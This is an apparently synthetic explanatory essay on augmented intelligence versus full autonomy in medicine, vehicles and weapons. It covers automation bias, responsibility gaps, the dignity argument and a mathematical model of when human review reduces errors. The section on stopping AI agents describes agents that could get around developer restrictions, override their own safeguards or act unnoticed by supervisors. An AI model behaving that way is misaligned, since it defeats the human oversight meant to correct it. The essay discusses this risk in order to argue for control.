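# Human Control or Full Autonomy in High-Stakes Systems

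## What separates the two design philosophies

Augmented intelligence and full autonomy are two ways of dividing a decision between a person and a machine. In augmented intelligence the machine informs or assists a person, who makes the decision. In full autonomy the machine chooses and carries out actions within its assigned task, and no person approves or watches each one. Designers of systems for hospitals, courts, cars, aircraft and weapons choose one approach or mix the two. People have argued over this choice since at least the 1950s, when computers could do very few of the jobs involved.

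The two design philosophies differ in whether a person must act before a system's output takes effect, so the same software can serve either. Take a program that reads mammograms and scores each one for suspicion of cancer. If a radiologist sees the score and decides whether to call the woman back, that is augmented intelligence. If the program clears low-scoring scans and no radiologist opens them, that is full autonomy for those scans. The program would keep clearing them even if all the staff were away, whereas under the first arrangement every scan would wait for a radiologist.

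The second hospital has what engineers call bounded autonomy, which is full autonomy that people restrict in advance to stated tasks, places, times or kinds of case. People there still exercise control, but they do so beforehand and over a whole class of scans, without looking at any particular one.

How high-stakes a system is depends on how severe the harm from a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much time there is to catch the mistake. Computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sorts applications into three tiers on roughly these grounds. The bottom tier includes applications such as film recommendations, and the middle tier includes medical, legal, environmental and financial systems. The top tier consists of life-critical systems such as pacemakers, aircraft and weapons, which have to act fast and may do irreversible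 harm.

The tiers are useful, but the three properties don't always occur together. In the stock market "flash crashes" that Shneiderman mentions, trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, yet market managers with good logs can often repair the damage. A surgeon may have days to think before an amputation, but a mistaken one can't be reversed. Time matters most directly to the choice between the two philosophies, because a person needs time to check a decision.

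### Where the idea came from

The basic idea came from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that solving a problem consists largely of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities. Machines can amplify the power to select, much as engines amplify muscle, so it seemed to follow that they could amplify intellectual power too.

Five years earlier, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues took a more practical approach in a report on air traffic control. They listed people as better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at working fast, applying steady force, repeating tasks and calculating. Designers can use such a list to give each job to whichever does it better, but the list goes out of date. Few people would now be so sure that humans are better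 at recognising patterns. A good division of labour can also change by the minute. Airline pilots usually handle both sideways and vertical navigation at takeoff, may leave vertical navigation to automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back during the descent.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, made the best-known early case for partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think, through tasks such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers take over this clerical work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

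He also gave people the important safety job of handling very improbable situations, because the probabilities of many rare events can add up to something too large to neglect. If a thousand different mishaps each have a one in 100,000 chance of happening on a given day, one of them will happen about every hundred days. A designer who has prepared for none of them will want a person there to respond.

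Licklider conceded, however, that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and he saw the partnership as an interim that might last 10 years or 500. He also refused to count every system with a person in it as a partnership. Some systems, he wrote, had been intended to be fully automatic but had fallen short, and their operators were there mainly to do the tasks that engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic". The distinction is still useful because the presence of a person in a system is little evidence that anyone designed the system around that person's judgement.

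Douglas Engelbart, of the Stanford Research Institute, named the idea augmentation in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) and brought it closer to an engineering programme. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and that person's tools, language and working methods. He sorted the processes in this system into those a person carries out alone, those a tool carries out without human intervention, and composites of the two. So even the founding text of augmentation has machines working unattended on parts of a job. The system counts as augmentation because of its overall purpose, which Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it.

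Licklider and Engelbart held similar views on who should decide. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of this history, finds a deep split between them, with Licklider building a teammate and Engelbart a tool, which seems overstated. Licklider did compare the computer to a colleague, but he gave it "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching and left evaluation to people. Companies have since adopted the language of augmentation as policy. IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023) commits the firm to AI that enhances human intelligence and does not replace it or operate independently of it.

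### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe the same choice by a person's place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot act on a case until a person approves. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, the human is out of the loop, and no person takes part in the individual case. Bonnie Docherty applied the three terms to weapons in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, and the Pentagon's weapon categories are similar.

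If the operator is distracted, a system with a human in the loop does not act, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead. The second arrangement doesn't fit neatly into either philosophy, since the human can veto an action but doesn't have to approve it. The value of that veto depends on the operator noticing a problem, understanding it and reaching the controls in time. This arrangement often ends in a handover, in which the machine transfers control to the person, sometimes with only seconds to spare.

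Such worries motivate the demand for "meaningful human control" of weapons. The standard is disputed, but it broadly requires that people have enough information, time and power to govern a use of force, so a button alone would not satisfy it.

"Human in the loop" has a second meaning that causes confusion. In machine learning, it often refers to people who label data or correct a model to improve it, and Tong uses it that way. A system can have many people doing this work even if no one takes part in its decision about a particular patient or target.

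### Four functions, one car

A single label for a whole system hides differences in how far each of its functions is automated. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale running from full human control to full computer control, and engineers relied on it for decades, more heavily than Sheridan had expected. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the scale into four, one for each function that a designer can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

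Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, about 14 metres a second, towards a stationary car 20 metres ahead.

1. Gathering information: radar or a camera measures the gap and the speed at which it is closing. The driver may be looking too.
2. Analysing it: software divides 20 metres by 14 metres a second and gets about 1.4 seconds to impact.
3. Choosing: the software compares that figure with thresholds its designers have set, and selects between doing nothing, sounding a warning and braking.
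4. Acting: the car applies its own brakes. Under hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres to stop, so it stops in time if it starts almost at once.

In this emergency the machine performs all four functions. Without the last two, the car would have only a collision warning, a form of augmented intelligence in which the machine senses and calculates and the driver decides whether to brake. Some cars have brake assist, which adds pressure when the driver hits the pedal, so most of the automation is in the fourth function. For the rest of the journey, the same driver may steer and choose the speed without help. We can therefore say whether a car is autonomous only for a particular function at a particular time.

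A designer would also leave the driver out because there is too little time to react. With 1.4 seconds before impact, a driver who needs a second and a half to react will hit the stationary car before touching the pedal. Asking for approval would be pointless, and a warning this late would be nearly useless. Many cars let the driver cancel the braking by steering or accelerating, which formally puts the driver on the loop, but nobody can supervise much in that time. Emergency braking is best described as bounded autonomy because it is limited to one action in one kind of emergency.

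Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automating a task changes the work people do and can give them new coordination duties, rather than simply removing the task. They therefore judged a design mainly by its effect on the person: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria. Real operators in complex plants don't think in four separate steps, and human factors researchers have complained that models of this type often fail to predict what those operators do. The scheme is still a good way to describe a design.

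### Shneiderman's objection

The four functions still rest on the assumption that more automation of a function means less human control over it. Shneiderman thinks this is wrong, and admits that he drew the same misleading line in his own textbook, with human control at one end and automation at the other. He makes the same complaint about the six levels engineers use to grade self-driving cars. He treats control and automation as separate dimensions, so a system can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure and steadies the shot, while its owner frames the picture, taps to move the focus and decides when to shoot.

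His most useful example is medical. Shneiderman takes devices that give pain relief after surgery and designs one for each combination:

- A morphine drip that delivers a fixed dose is low on both automation and control.
- A pump that sets doses from the time of day and body sensors is high on automation and low on control. (The sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels.)
- A pump with a trigger for the patient is high on control and low on automation. To prevent overdoses it locks for 6 to 10 minutes after each dose and caps the total over a few hours.
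- The version he prefers is high on both. The patient squeezes the trigger, software chooses a suitable dose, the patient can find out why there are limits, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

The fourth pump seriously weakens the idea that a designer must give up control to get automation, because it has more of both than the drip. But if the patient squeezes the trigger and the software calculates that another dose would be too much, the pump does not deliver it. The machine controls that dose, however much control the patient has had over the rest of the day. A system can be high on both dimensions overall because the overall rating covers many functions and moments. When person and machine disagree about a single action, only one can prevail, and the two philosophies still differ on which should.

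Shneiderman accepts that some cases force the choice. He classes airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons as high in automation and low in human control because nobody has time to intervene. He also lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to do, so placing a device on his chart is a matter of judgement, and a manufacturer could easily rate its own product too favourably. A recent overview, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), keeps his two dimensions and identifies a danger in each imbalance. Over-automation leaves people with too little control, while over-control leaves the machine doing too little to help or restrain them.

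### Automation bias and the three comparisons

Giving a person the final decision does not ensure that they will make it well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. For example, a doctor might approve a wrong dose because the software suggested it, or a radiologist might miss a tumour because the software left it unmarked. Someone who follows an algorithm's recommendations only slightly too often is also biased, so IBM's definition of the bias as a tendency "to always follow" them is too strong. IBM also describes the opposite failing, resistance, in which people decline to use the AI or override its advice. An override is a person's decision to reject or reverse what the machine recommends or does. It can rescue a patient or spoil a correct answer, so a count of overrides alone doesn't show whether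 they helped.

If a radiologist accepts every recommendation a program makes, the hospital gets the same results as it would from full autonomy, even if it calls the system augmented intelligence. So we have to measure what the person adds, and the answer depends on whether we compare the pair with the radiologist alone or the program alone. If the radiologist alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, the program alone finds 90, and the radiologist using the program finds 86, the pair finds six more than the radiologist but four fewer than the program.

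| Comparison | Result | What it tells the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 6 more cancers found | The program helps the radiologist |
| Pair against the machine alone | 4 fewer | The radiologist's involvement costs detections |
| Pair against the better of the two | 4 fewer | Combining them was not the best option |

If the solo scores were swapped, so that the radiologist found 90 and the program 80, and the pair still found 86, the first two results would change places. The pair would find 4 fewer than the radiologist alone and 6 more than the program alone. The third result would stay at minus 4. Only a pair that found more than 90 would show complementarity, where person and machine together do better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this "human-AI synergy" and use "human augmentation"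 for a gain over the person alone. The second term is unfortunate because it sounds like an endorsement of augmented intelligence but ignores how well the machine performs alone.

Much of the research compares people working with AI only to people working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect experiments on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. They gathered 1,955 measurements of how these pairs performed against people alone, and only 171 of them, about 9 per cent, came with a test of the AI by itself. A hospital may be able to use the other 91 per cent to decide whether to buy a tool for its doctors, but not to find out whether doctors using the tool do better than the tool alone.

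Even the third comparison can mislead if it counts every error alike. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in settings such as radiology and bail, it may be worth keeping people involved even where the AI is more accurate on average, provided they prevent some of the rare, very harmful mistakes. They suggest weighting errors by their expected harm. For example, a machine alone might make 10 dosing errors in 1,000 prescriptions, one of them fatal, while a pharmacist using the machine makes 14, none fatal. The machine alone is more accurate, but if a death counts as much as 100 ordinary errors, its weighted total is 109 and the pair's is 14. Experiments are poorly suited to detecting such rare mistakes. Some in the 2024 review measured accuracy on as few as 15 images and others on as many as 500, so a mistake that occurs once in a thousand cases would probably never have appeared.

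## The arguments for human control and for autonomy

The simplest reason to keep a person in a decision is that they can catch a serious error, as when a pharmacist stops the one fatal prescription in a thousand. But the arguments on both sides go beyond error rates, and some of them would still matter if nobody made errors.

### Cases that nobody planned for

The oldest argument for human control is that designers can't list in advance every situation a system will meet, but a person can respond sensibly to one that nobody listed. So where a mistake could kill, a person should make the decision, or at least be able to reverse it. Licklider argued this way in 1960, and engineers still do. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) starts from the difficulty of planning for every case in systems where errors can be catastrophic.

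They also give the best reply, that the second premise can fail just when it matters. They imagine an airport where software recommends how to fit an aircraft making an unplanned landing into the queue. The example was inspired by a 2023 incident in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and an overloaded controller missed a chance to land it sooner. An unusual case may push the software to the limits of its design, so that its recommendation keeps changing or makes no sense to the controller. The controller may then ignore the recommendation or follow it without understanding it, so the unusual case hampers the person as well as the software.

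The argument survives if the person has time, and has information that doesn't come from the failing machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, give an example where people had both. In 1980 American warning computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and staff discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. (The article they cite for this is about a similar alarm in 1979.)

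### Someone has to answer for it

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument about responsibility. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft with no crew that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done it, we would try the pilot for a war crime. His argument runs:

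1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for this attack, because a machine that learns from experience makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer can't either, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine can't, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. So it is wrong to send such machines to war.

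This is the "responsibility gap", a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Sparrow supports the first premise by arguing that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody will answer for killing them, and that courts can't deter war crimes if they can't identify the guilty. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to take the blame.

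Sparrow's argument is narrower than people often assume, because it concerns machines that form and revise their own aims. He accepts that existing weapons are more like artillery, where the officer who fires takes responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place. A system that is fully autonomous only because nobody approves each action may therefore leave no gap in responsibility.

The responsibility gap is also a problem for augmented intelligence, because having a person fire the weapon doesn't obviously close it. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose screen shows icons that software has marked as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for firing if the software is wrong.

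Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give the strongest reply, which disputes the third premise. They take up the child soldiers and point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children. Nobody thinks the children's partial independence relieves him of responsibility for the killings. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for the results. They think the same applies to an officer or minister who deploys an incompetent machine, which seems right. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise looks for responsibility along the military chain of command. John Danaher, in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, points out that the law already has doctrines for people who do wrong through others. Campaigners are unconvinced, and Human Rights Watch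 (2026) still counts the erosion of accountability among its main objections.

Simpson and Müller do concede a smaller gap, in blame. Suppose engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it. People may die without anyone being at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. A well-made weapon could also kill some civilians without anyone being to blame, so we need to ask how reliable it has to be.

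Their answer isn't simply "reliable enough to reduce total deaths". They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so we expect 40 deaths. Three of the policies they discuss are:

| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for all | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
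| Help everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

The second policy saves more lives than the first, but it leaves a million people facing five times their original risk for other people's benefit. The third makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think killer robots are permissible only if they resemble the third policy. The robots spare the soldiers of the army that uses them, so they must also put the enemy's civilians in less danger than human troops would, and in as little danger as the technology allows. A fleet of driverless cars that reduced total deaths but killed more cyclists would fail the same test.

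One weakness of the comparison is that it ignores how autonomous weapons might affect the number of wars. Governments that risk no soldiers may start more wars, which could put civilians in more danger overall even if each war harmed fewer of them. Amanda Sharkey (2018) treats this as a separate kind of objection to autonomous weapons, alongside doubts about the technology and moral objections to machines killing people.

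### The person who takes the blame

One way to close the gap is to hold the officer responsible anyway, but Sparrow thinks this is unfair to an officer who couldn't control the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish later called the general pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

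Her observation suggests an argument against token human control. After an accident, people tend to blame the person closest to the controls, who may have had too little time, information or power to prevent it. So a company or an army that puts someone in the loop may gain someone to blame without gaining any more control. If an attendant sits beside a machine for months and then has two seconds to correct it, the attendant's presence only formally meets the demand that someone be answerable.

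The company could end the unfairness either by giving the attendant enough warning and authority to do the job or by removing the attendant and accepting liability itself. Elish's point is compatible with both, so it doesn't show that the attendant should be removed. Removing the attendant also doesn't guarantee that people will blame the manufacturer, since they could blame the injured pedestrian or nobody. And an attendant who is unfairly blamed for one accident may have prevented several others, so we have to judge the fairness of the blame separately from the safety of the arrangement.

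### Whether a machine may decide to kill

So far a sufficiently reliable machine with a clearly responsible owner would meet most of the objections. The dignity argument is different, because it would apply even to a perfect machine:

1. Human worth demands that whoever decides to kill a person should grasp what taking a life means.
2. A machine only matches sensor readings to a description of a target.
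3. So a machine that selects and kills a person wrongs that person, even if a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

Heyns (2017), a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, calls this "death by algorithm" and has complained that it treats people as pests. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argued more carefully in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that it matters how people die, including how the decision to kill them was made, as well as whether they die. In its summary of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC now says that delegating such decisions also diminishes the moral agency of the people who use the weapon.

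Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, disputes the dignity argument in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), on the ICRC's own blog. She argues that if dignity rests on our ability to make our own choices, every weapon that kills us violates it, including a missile fired by a human crew. If dignity is instead a high rank that all humans share, then perhaps nothing of lower rank may kill us, but this would lead to the absurd conclusion that bacteria violate our dignity too. She recommends dropping the word until its users agree on what it means.

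Her reply works well against the slogans, but it doesn't quite address the ICRC's version, which is about how someone reached the decision rather than what the weapon does to the victim. We do sometimes care about how decisions are reached. For example, a prisoner sentenced by a coin toss has a complaint even if a judge would have given the same sentence. But an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider its victims individually either, so anyone who uses the argument against autonomous weapons has to explain why it doesn't also apply to artillery.

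The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that such violations would often be invisible in practice. That makes a ban harder to enforce, but an unseen violation can still be wrong, just as it is wrong to secretly read someone's letters even if they never find out.

The argument is also of little use to designers of civilian systems. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, whom Pop quotes and criticises, distinguish between a machine that kills someone by accident and one programmed to kill. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian is in the first group. Critics of automated sentencing or medical decisions may have a related complaint about being judged by a machine, but they would have to argue it separately.

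The ICRC would ban only some autonomous weapons, as one of its officials stressed to reporters in August 2026 (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*). It would prohibit those whose effects users can't adequately predict and those designed or used to target people directly. It would limit the others by type of target, area, duration and situation, and require effective human supervision. Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC, call the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line". Larson reports that experts know of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, though this must exclude landmines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons.

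Most of this policy can be justified without the dignity argument. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues from law, not ethics. The law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they can't pass that judgement to a machine. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, so they have to judge every strike it might make, over the whole area and period. Nobody can do this unless the possibilities are few, so the law in effect requires any autonomy to be tightly bounded. States are still arguing about whether to write such limits into a treaty, and A News reports that their November 2026 conference only extended the expert talks.

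### Stopping a system whose goals have gone wrong

Mitchell and colleagues discuss AI agents, software that makes plans and carries them out. They argue that nobody can fully predict what an agent will do, and that each increase in its control gives it more ways to do harm outside the limits people set. They add that people who keep some control can say "no" when an agent departs from human goals. They conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

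They use "fully autonomous" to mean the top of a five-step scale. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between paths, picks tools and decides when to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance. On the lower steps, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around such restrictions that they didn't foresee. An automatic emergency brake is far from the top of this scale, even though it acts without the driver's approval.

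They reviewed products and research and judged how more autonomy would affect 14 values such as safety, privacy and efficiency, but they didn't measure accidents. They think more autonomous agents could be more helpful and efficient, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit. Their argument about what could go wrong is stronger. If an agent can override its own safeguards, the harm from one bad plan may outweigh the benefits of many good ones.

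Mitchell and colleagues write that supporters of full autonomy hope very capable AI will help with problems such as hunger and climate change, but they answer that such AI should still leave people some control. A harder objection to answer is that the power to veto an agent's actions may achieve little. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent using a computer as a person would can delete files or spend money without setting off any alarm, and a supervisor can't veto an action that nobody notices. This is a good reason to build better alarms and reliable off switches, which they also want, rather than to give up on having an off switch.

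### Speed, stamina and broken links

Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, explains why militaries want them. In air combat, the time available to react may become shorter than the time a person needs to decide. The radio link between a weapon and its operator can also fail, and an enemy will try to jam it. On this argument, a weapon must be able to act alone, because in these situations one that has to wait for approval will act too late or not at all.

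A related premise is that machines don't tire. Mitchell and colleagues accept that mood, hunger and lack of sleep don't affect an agent as they do a person, but they note that language models can still be inconsistent, responding differently to similar situations. A machine can also repeat the same mistake for hours, in every installed copy.

These premises are often true, but they support autonomy only for the tasks and moments where they hold. The guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship fire faster than the crew could approve each shot, yet the ICRC notes that a human operator can suspend an attack. The need for speed in firing these guns does not justify letting software decide whether the ship should sail into a war zone.

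The same reply is weaker when a drone loses its communication link. Designers can program the drone to hold its fire and return home, which is safe for civilians, but an enemy can then defeat every drone by jamming the link. An army that accepts this rule gives up some military strength, and supporters of human control should admit that.

### The robot without fear

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, makes the most ambitious moral case for autonomous weapons. He argues that robots could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers break those laws partly out of fear or anger, which robots don't feel. A robot also doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is clearly identified. According to Simpson and Müller, his test is whether fewer lives would be lost. The ICRC's 2018 report likewise identifies better results as the main ethical argument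 for these weapons.

The best reply is that obeying a rule requires recognising when it applies. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands a second before a strike is no longer a lawful target. The ICRC's position paper stresses how quickly a person's status can change. A robot that can't recognise surrender will shoot him even without emotion. Soldiers also hold their fire out of pity, so removing emotion removes a reason for restraint as well as a cause of crimes.

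Arkin was making a forecast about machines that didn't yet exist, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey made the opposite forecast. Simpson and Müller call the question deep and difficult, but tests and battlefield records could help to answer it.

### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

The civilian version of Arkin's argument needs no claims about emotion:

1. On a given task, the machine alone makes fewer deadly errors than the person and the machine together.
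2. Nothing else at stake is worth the extra deaths.
3. So keeping a person in the decision is wrong.

As with the cancer scans, the first premise doesn't follow just because the machine is more accurate than a person working alone, since a less accurate doctor may still catch some of the software's errors.

A defender of human control can dispute the second premise even if the study is perfect. The extra deaths might fall on different people, as with the cyclists, or patients might accept a slightly higher risk in return for a doctor who can explain the decision and answer for it. But if the machine's advantage were large, these reasons would be hard to justify to the relatives of those who died.

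### Tools, agents and competition

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way to get the benefits of powerful AI without the risk that it would act on bad goals. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about such goals. His model was Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to you but leaves you free to ignore it. A far more capable "tool" could likewise calculate the best action and present it with its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an "agent" would carry it out. He argued that developers could build tools, since much of the danger comes from acting and much of the benefit from calculating.

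The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools. Using a tool is slower because someone has to read its advice before acting, so a trading firm that lets software place its own orders will beat one that doesn't. Gwern also thought that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, and can learn from the results of its own actions. The owner of a good tool would therefore be under constant pressure to let it act. Sparrow had already argued that once one country has weapons that need no human oversight, every other country has a strong incentive to get them.

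The market has so far moved in the direction Gwern expected. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies began marketing AI agents widely in late 2024. But a prediction that agents will win in the market doesn't show that they should. Competition that leads every firm to drop a safety check is a standard argument for regulation.

Countries have also given up weapons before. Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, and the ICRC points to the ban on blinding lasers, which came before armies had widely used them. These precedents are encouraging but not strong, because autonomous weapons could give an army a much larger advantage than blinding lasers would have, and their software is harder to inspect than a minefield.

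### What evidence can and can't settle

Most of these arguments combine a factual claim with a moral one, so the two sides can agree about the accident records and still disagree about whether a human should control the system.

| Question | Evidence that would help | Moral question left over |
|---|---|---|
| Do people rescue unforeseen cases? | How often operators prevent harm, and how often they cause it | How many ordinary errors one rescue is worth |
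| Is someone answerable? | Whom courts and investigators actually hold responsible | Whether that is fair, and whether a death with nobody to blame is worse |
| Would robots obey the laws of war better? | Civilian deaths and unlawful attacks in comparable operations | Whether better results are enough |
| Will agents displace tools? | What companies and armies buy and how they use it | Whether to allow it |
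| May a machine decide to kill a person? | None that would decide it | All of it |

Some of the factual questions are also much harder to answer than others. A hospital can compare software with doctors on the same thousand scans, but nobody can compare the same decade with and without autonomous weapons to see whether they cause more wars.

Supporters of the dignity argument should be willing to say how many more deaths they would accept to keep humans in control. Suppose we learned that human soldiers would kill 15 civilians in an operation and autonomous weapons would kill 10. Someone who would still send the soldiers has to think that human judgement is worth five lives. Anyone who would send the weapons instead has to say whether they would still do so to save one life.

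## What theory predicts about adding a human check

A person who checks a machine's output can catch mistakes but can also reject correct outputs. Whether the check makes the system safer depends on how often each happens.

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows a cancer. Let the machine err with probability e. When it errs, let the person catch the error with probability h, and when it is correct, let them wrongly reject its output with probability f. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one, and rejecting a right one gives a wrong one. So a final error can happen in two ways:

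- The machine errs and the person misses it, with probability e(1 − h).
- The machine is correct and the person rejects its output, with probability (1 − e)f.

The combined error rate is e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f. The machine alone has an error rate of e, so the check helps only if the person catches more errors than they introduce, which means eh must be greater than (1 − e)f.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the person catches half of the machine's errors (h = 0.5) and wrongly rejects 3 per cent of its correct outputs (f = 0.03). In 1,000 cases we would expect:

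| | Machine errs 10% of the time | Machine errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the person catches | 50 | 10 |
| Correct outputs the person rejects | 27 | 29.4 |
| Errors left | 77 (7.7%) | 39.4 (3.94%) |

The check reduces the first machine's errors but nearly doubles the second's, even though the person is equally good in both cases, because a better machine leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. With these values of h and f, the check leaves the error rate unchanged when the machine errs about 5.7 per cent of the time.

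In yes-or-no decisions, the check therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, which we can find out from a record of them. The person is right in 50 of 77 overrides with the first machine, but in only about a quarter with the second.

Some models leave f out. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, assume that a reviewer can correct the machine's errors but never adds any. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right. These simplifications are reasonable for studying how to pay reviewers or which cases to send them, but not for deciding whether to have a reviewer, because in both models a reviewer can only help.

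In practice f can be large. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs that commercial face recognition software would match. At the strictest security setting they studied, the volunteers missed 21 per cent of the false matches and wrongly rejected 33 per cent of the true ones. At those rates, a human check would reduce errors only if more than about 29 per cent of the software's matches were wrong. This threshold would be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately picked the hardest true matches and counted "I am not sure" as a rejection.

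### When some errors do more harm

A wrongly rejected match may only mean a second look at someone's passport, while a wrongly accepted one could lead to a false arrest. If a caught error would have done H times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the check reduces total harm when H is greater than (1 − e)f ÷ (eh). For the machine that errs 2 per cent of the time, this threshold is 0.0294 ÷ 0.01, or about 2.9. The check therefore reduces total harm when H is above about 2.9, even though it nearly doubles the number of errors.

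The required ratio rises quickly as the machine improves. With the same illustrative h and f:

| Machine's error rate | How many times worse a caught error must be |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 |
| 2% | 2.9 |
| 0.1% | 60 |
| 0.01% | 600 |

Even 600 may be easy to meet if a wrong rejection only makes a patient wait an hour for a prescription while a wrong dose could kill them. But rejecting an output isn't always the cautious choice. A radiologist who dismisses a correct cancer alert does as much harm as software that never raised it.

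The value of a human check also depends on which errors the person catches. Suppose one of the second machine's 20 errors is fatal and counts as much as 100 ordinary ones. A person who catches ten ordinary errors prevents 10 units of harm and adds about 29 through wrong rejections. A person who catches the fatal error and nine ordinary ones prevents 109 units. Both have h = 0.5, so we can't distinguish them by their average catch rate.

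The theory supports human control most strongly when errors are rare but catastrophic. Suppose a machine makes a catastrophic error once in 10,000 cases and the person catches only one in ten of them. With f still at 3 per cent, the check does more good than harm if the catastrophe is more than about 3,000 times as bad as a wrong rejection, which many deaths would be. Unfortunately, these rates are hard to measure. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the standard statistical rule that it takes about 3/q audited cases, all error-free, to show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below q. For a rate of one in 10,000, that means about 30,000 error-free cases.

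### Suspicious and trusting reviewers

An employer might hope to raise h by telling reviewers to be more careful. But a reviewer who becomes more suspicious will also reject more correct outputs. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, separates a person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, called sensitivity, from their willingness to reject. If we assume that the evidence for and against an output follows ordinary bell curves, we can keep the illustrative reviewer's sensitivity fixed and vary only their willingness to reject. With a machine that errs 2 per cent of the time:

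| Reviewer | h | f | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only when almost certain | 0.11 | 0.001 | 1.9% |
| As before | 0.50 | 0.03 | 3.9% |
| Suspicious | 0.80 | 0.15 | 15% |

The suspicious reviewer catches the most errors but produces by far the worst results, at least if all errors count equally. The reviewer who almost never intervenes does slightly better than the machine alone. So a weaker person can still improve a stronger machine's results, but the improvement is small and depends on the person rarely intervening.

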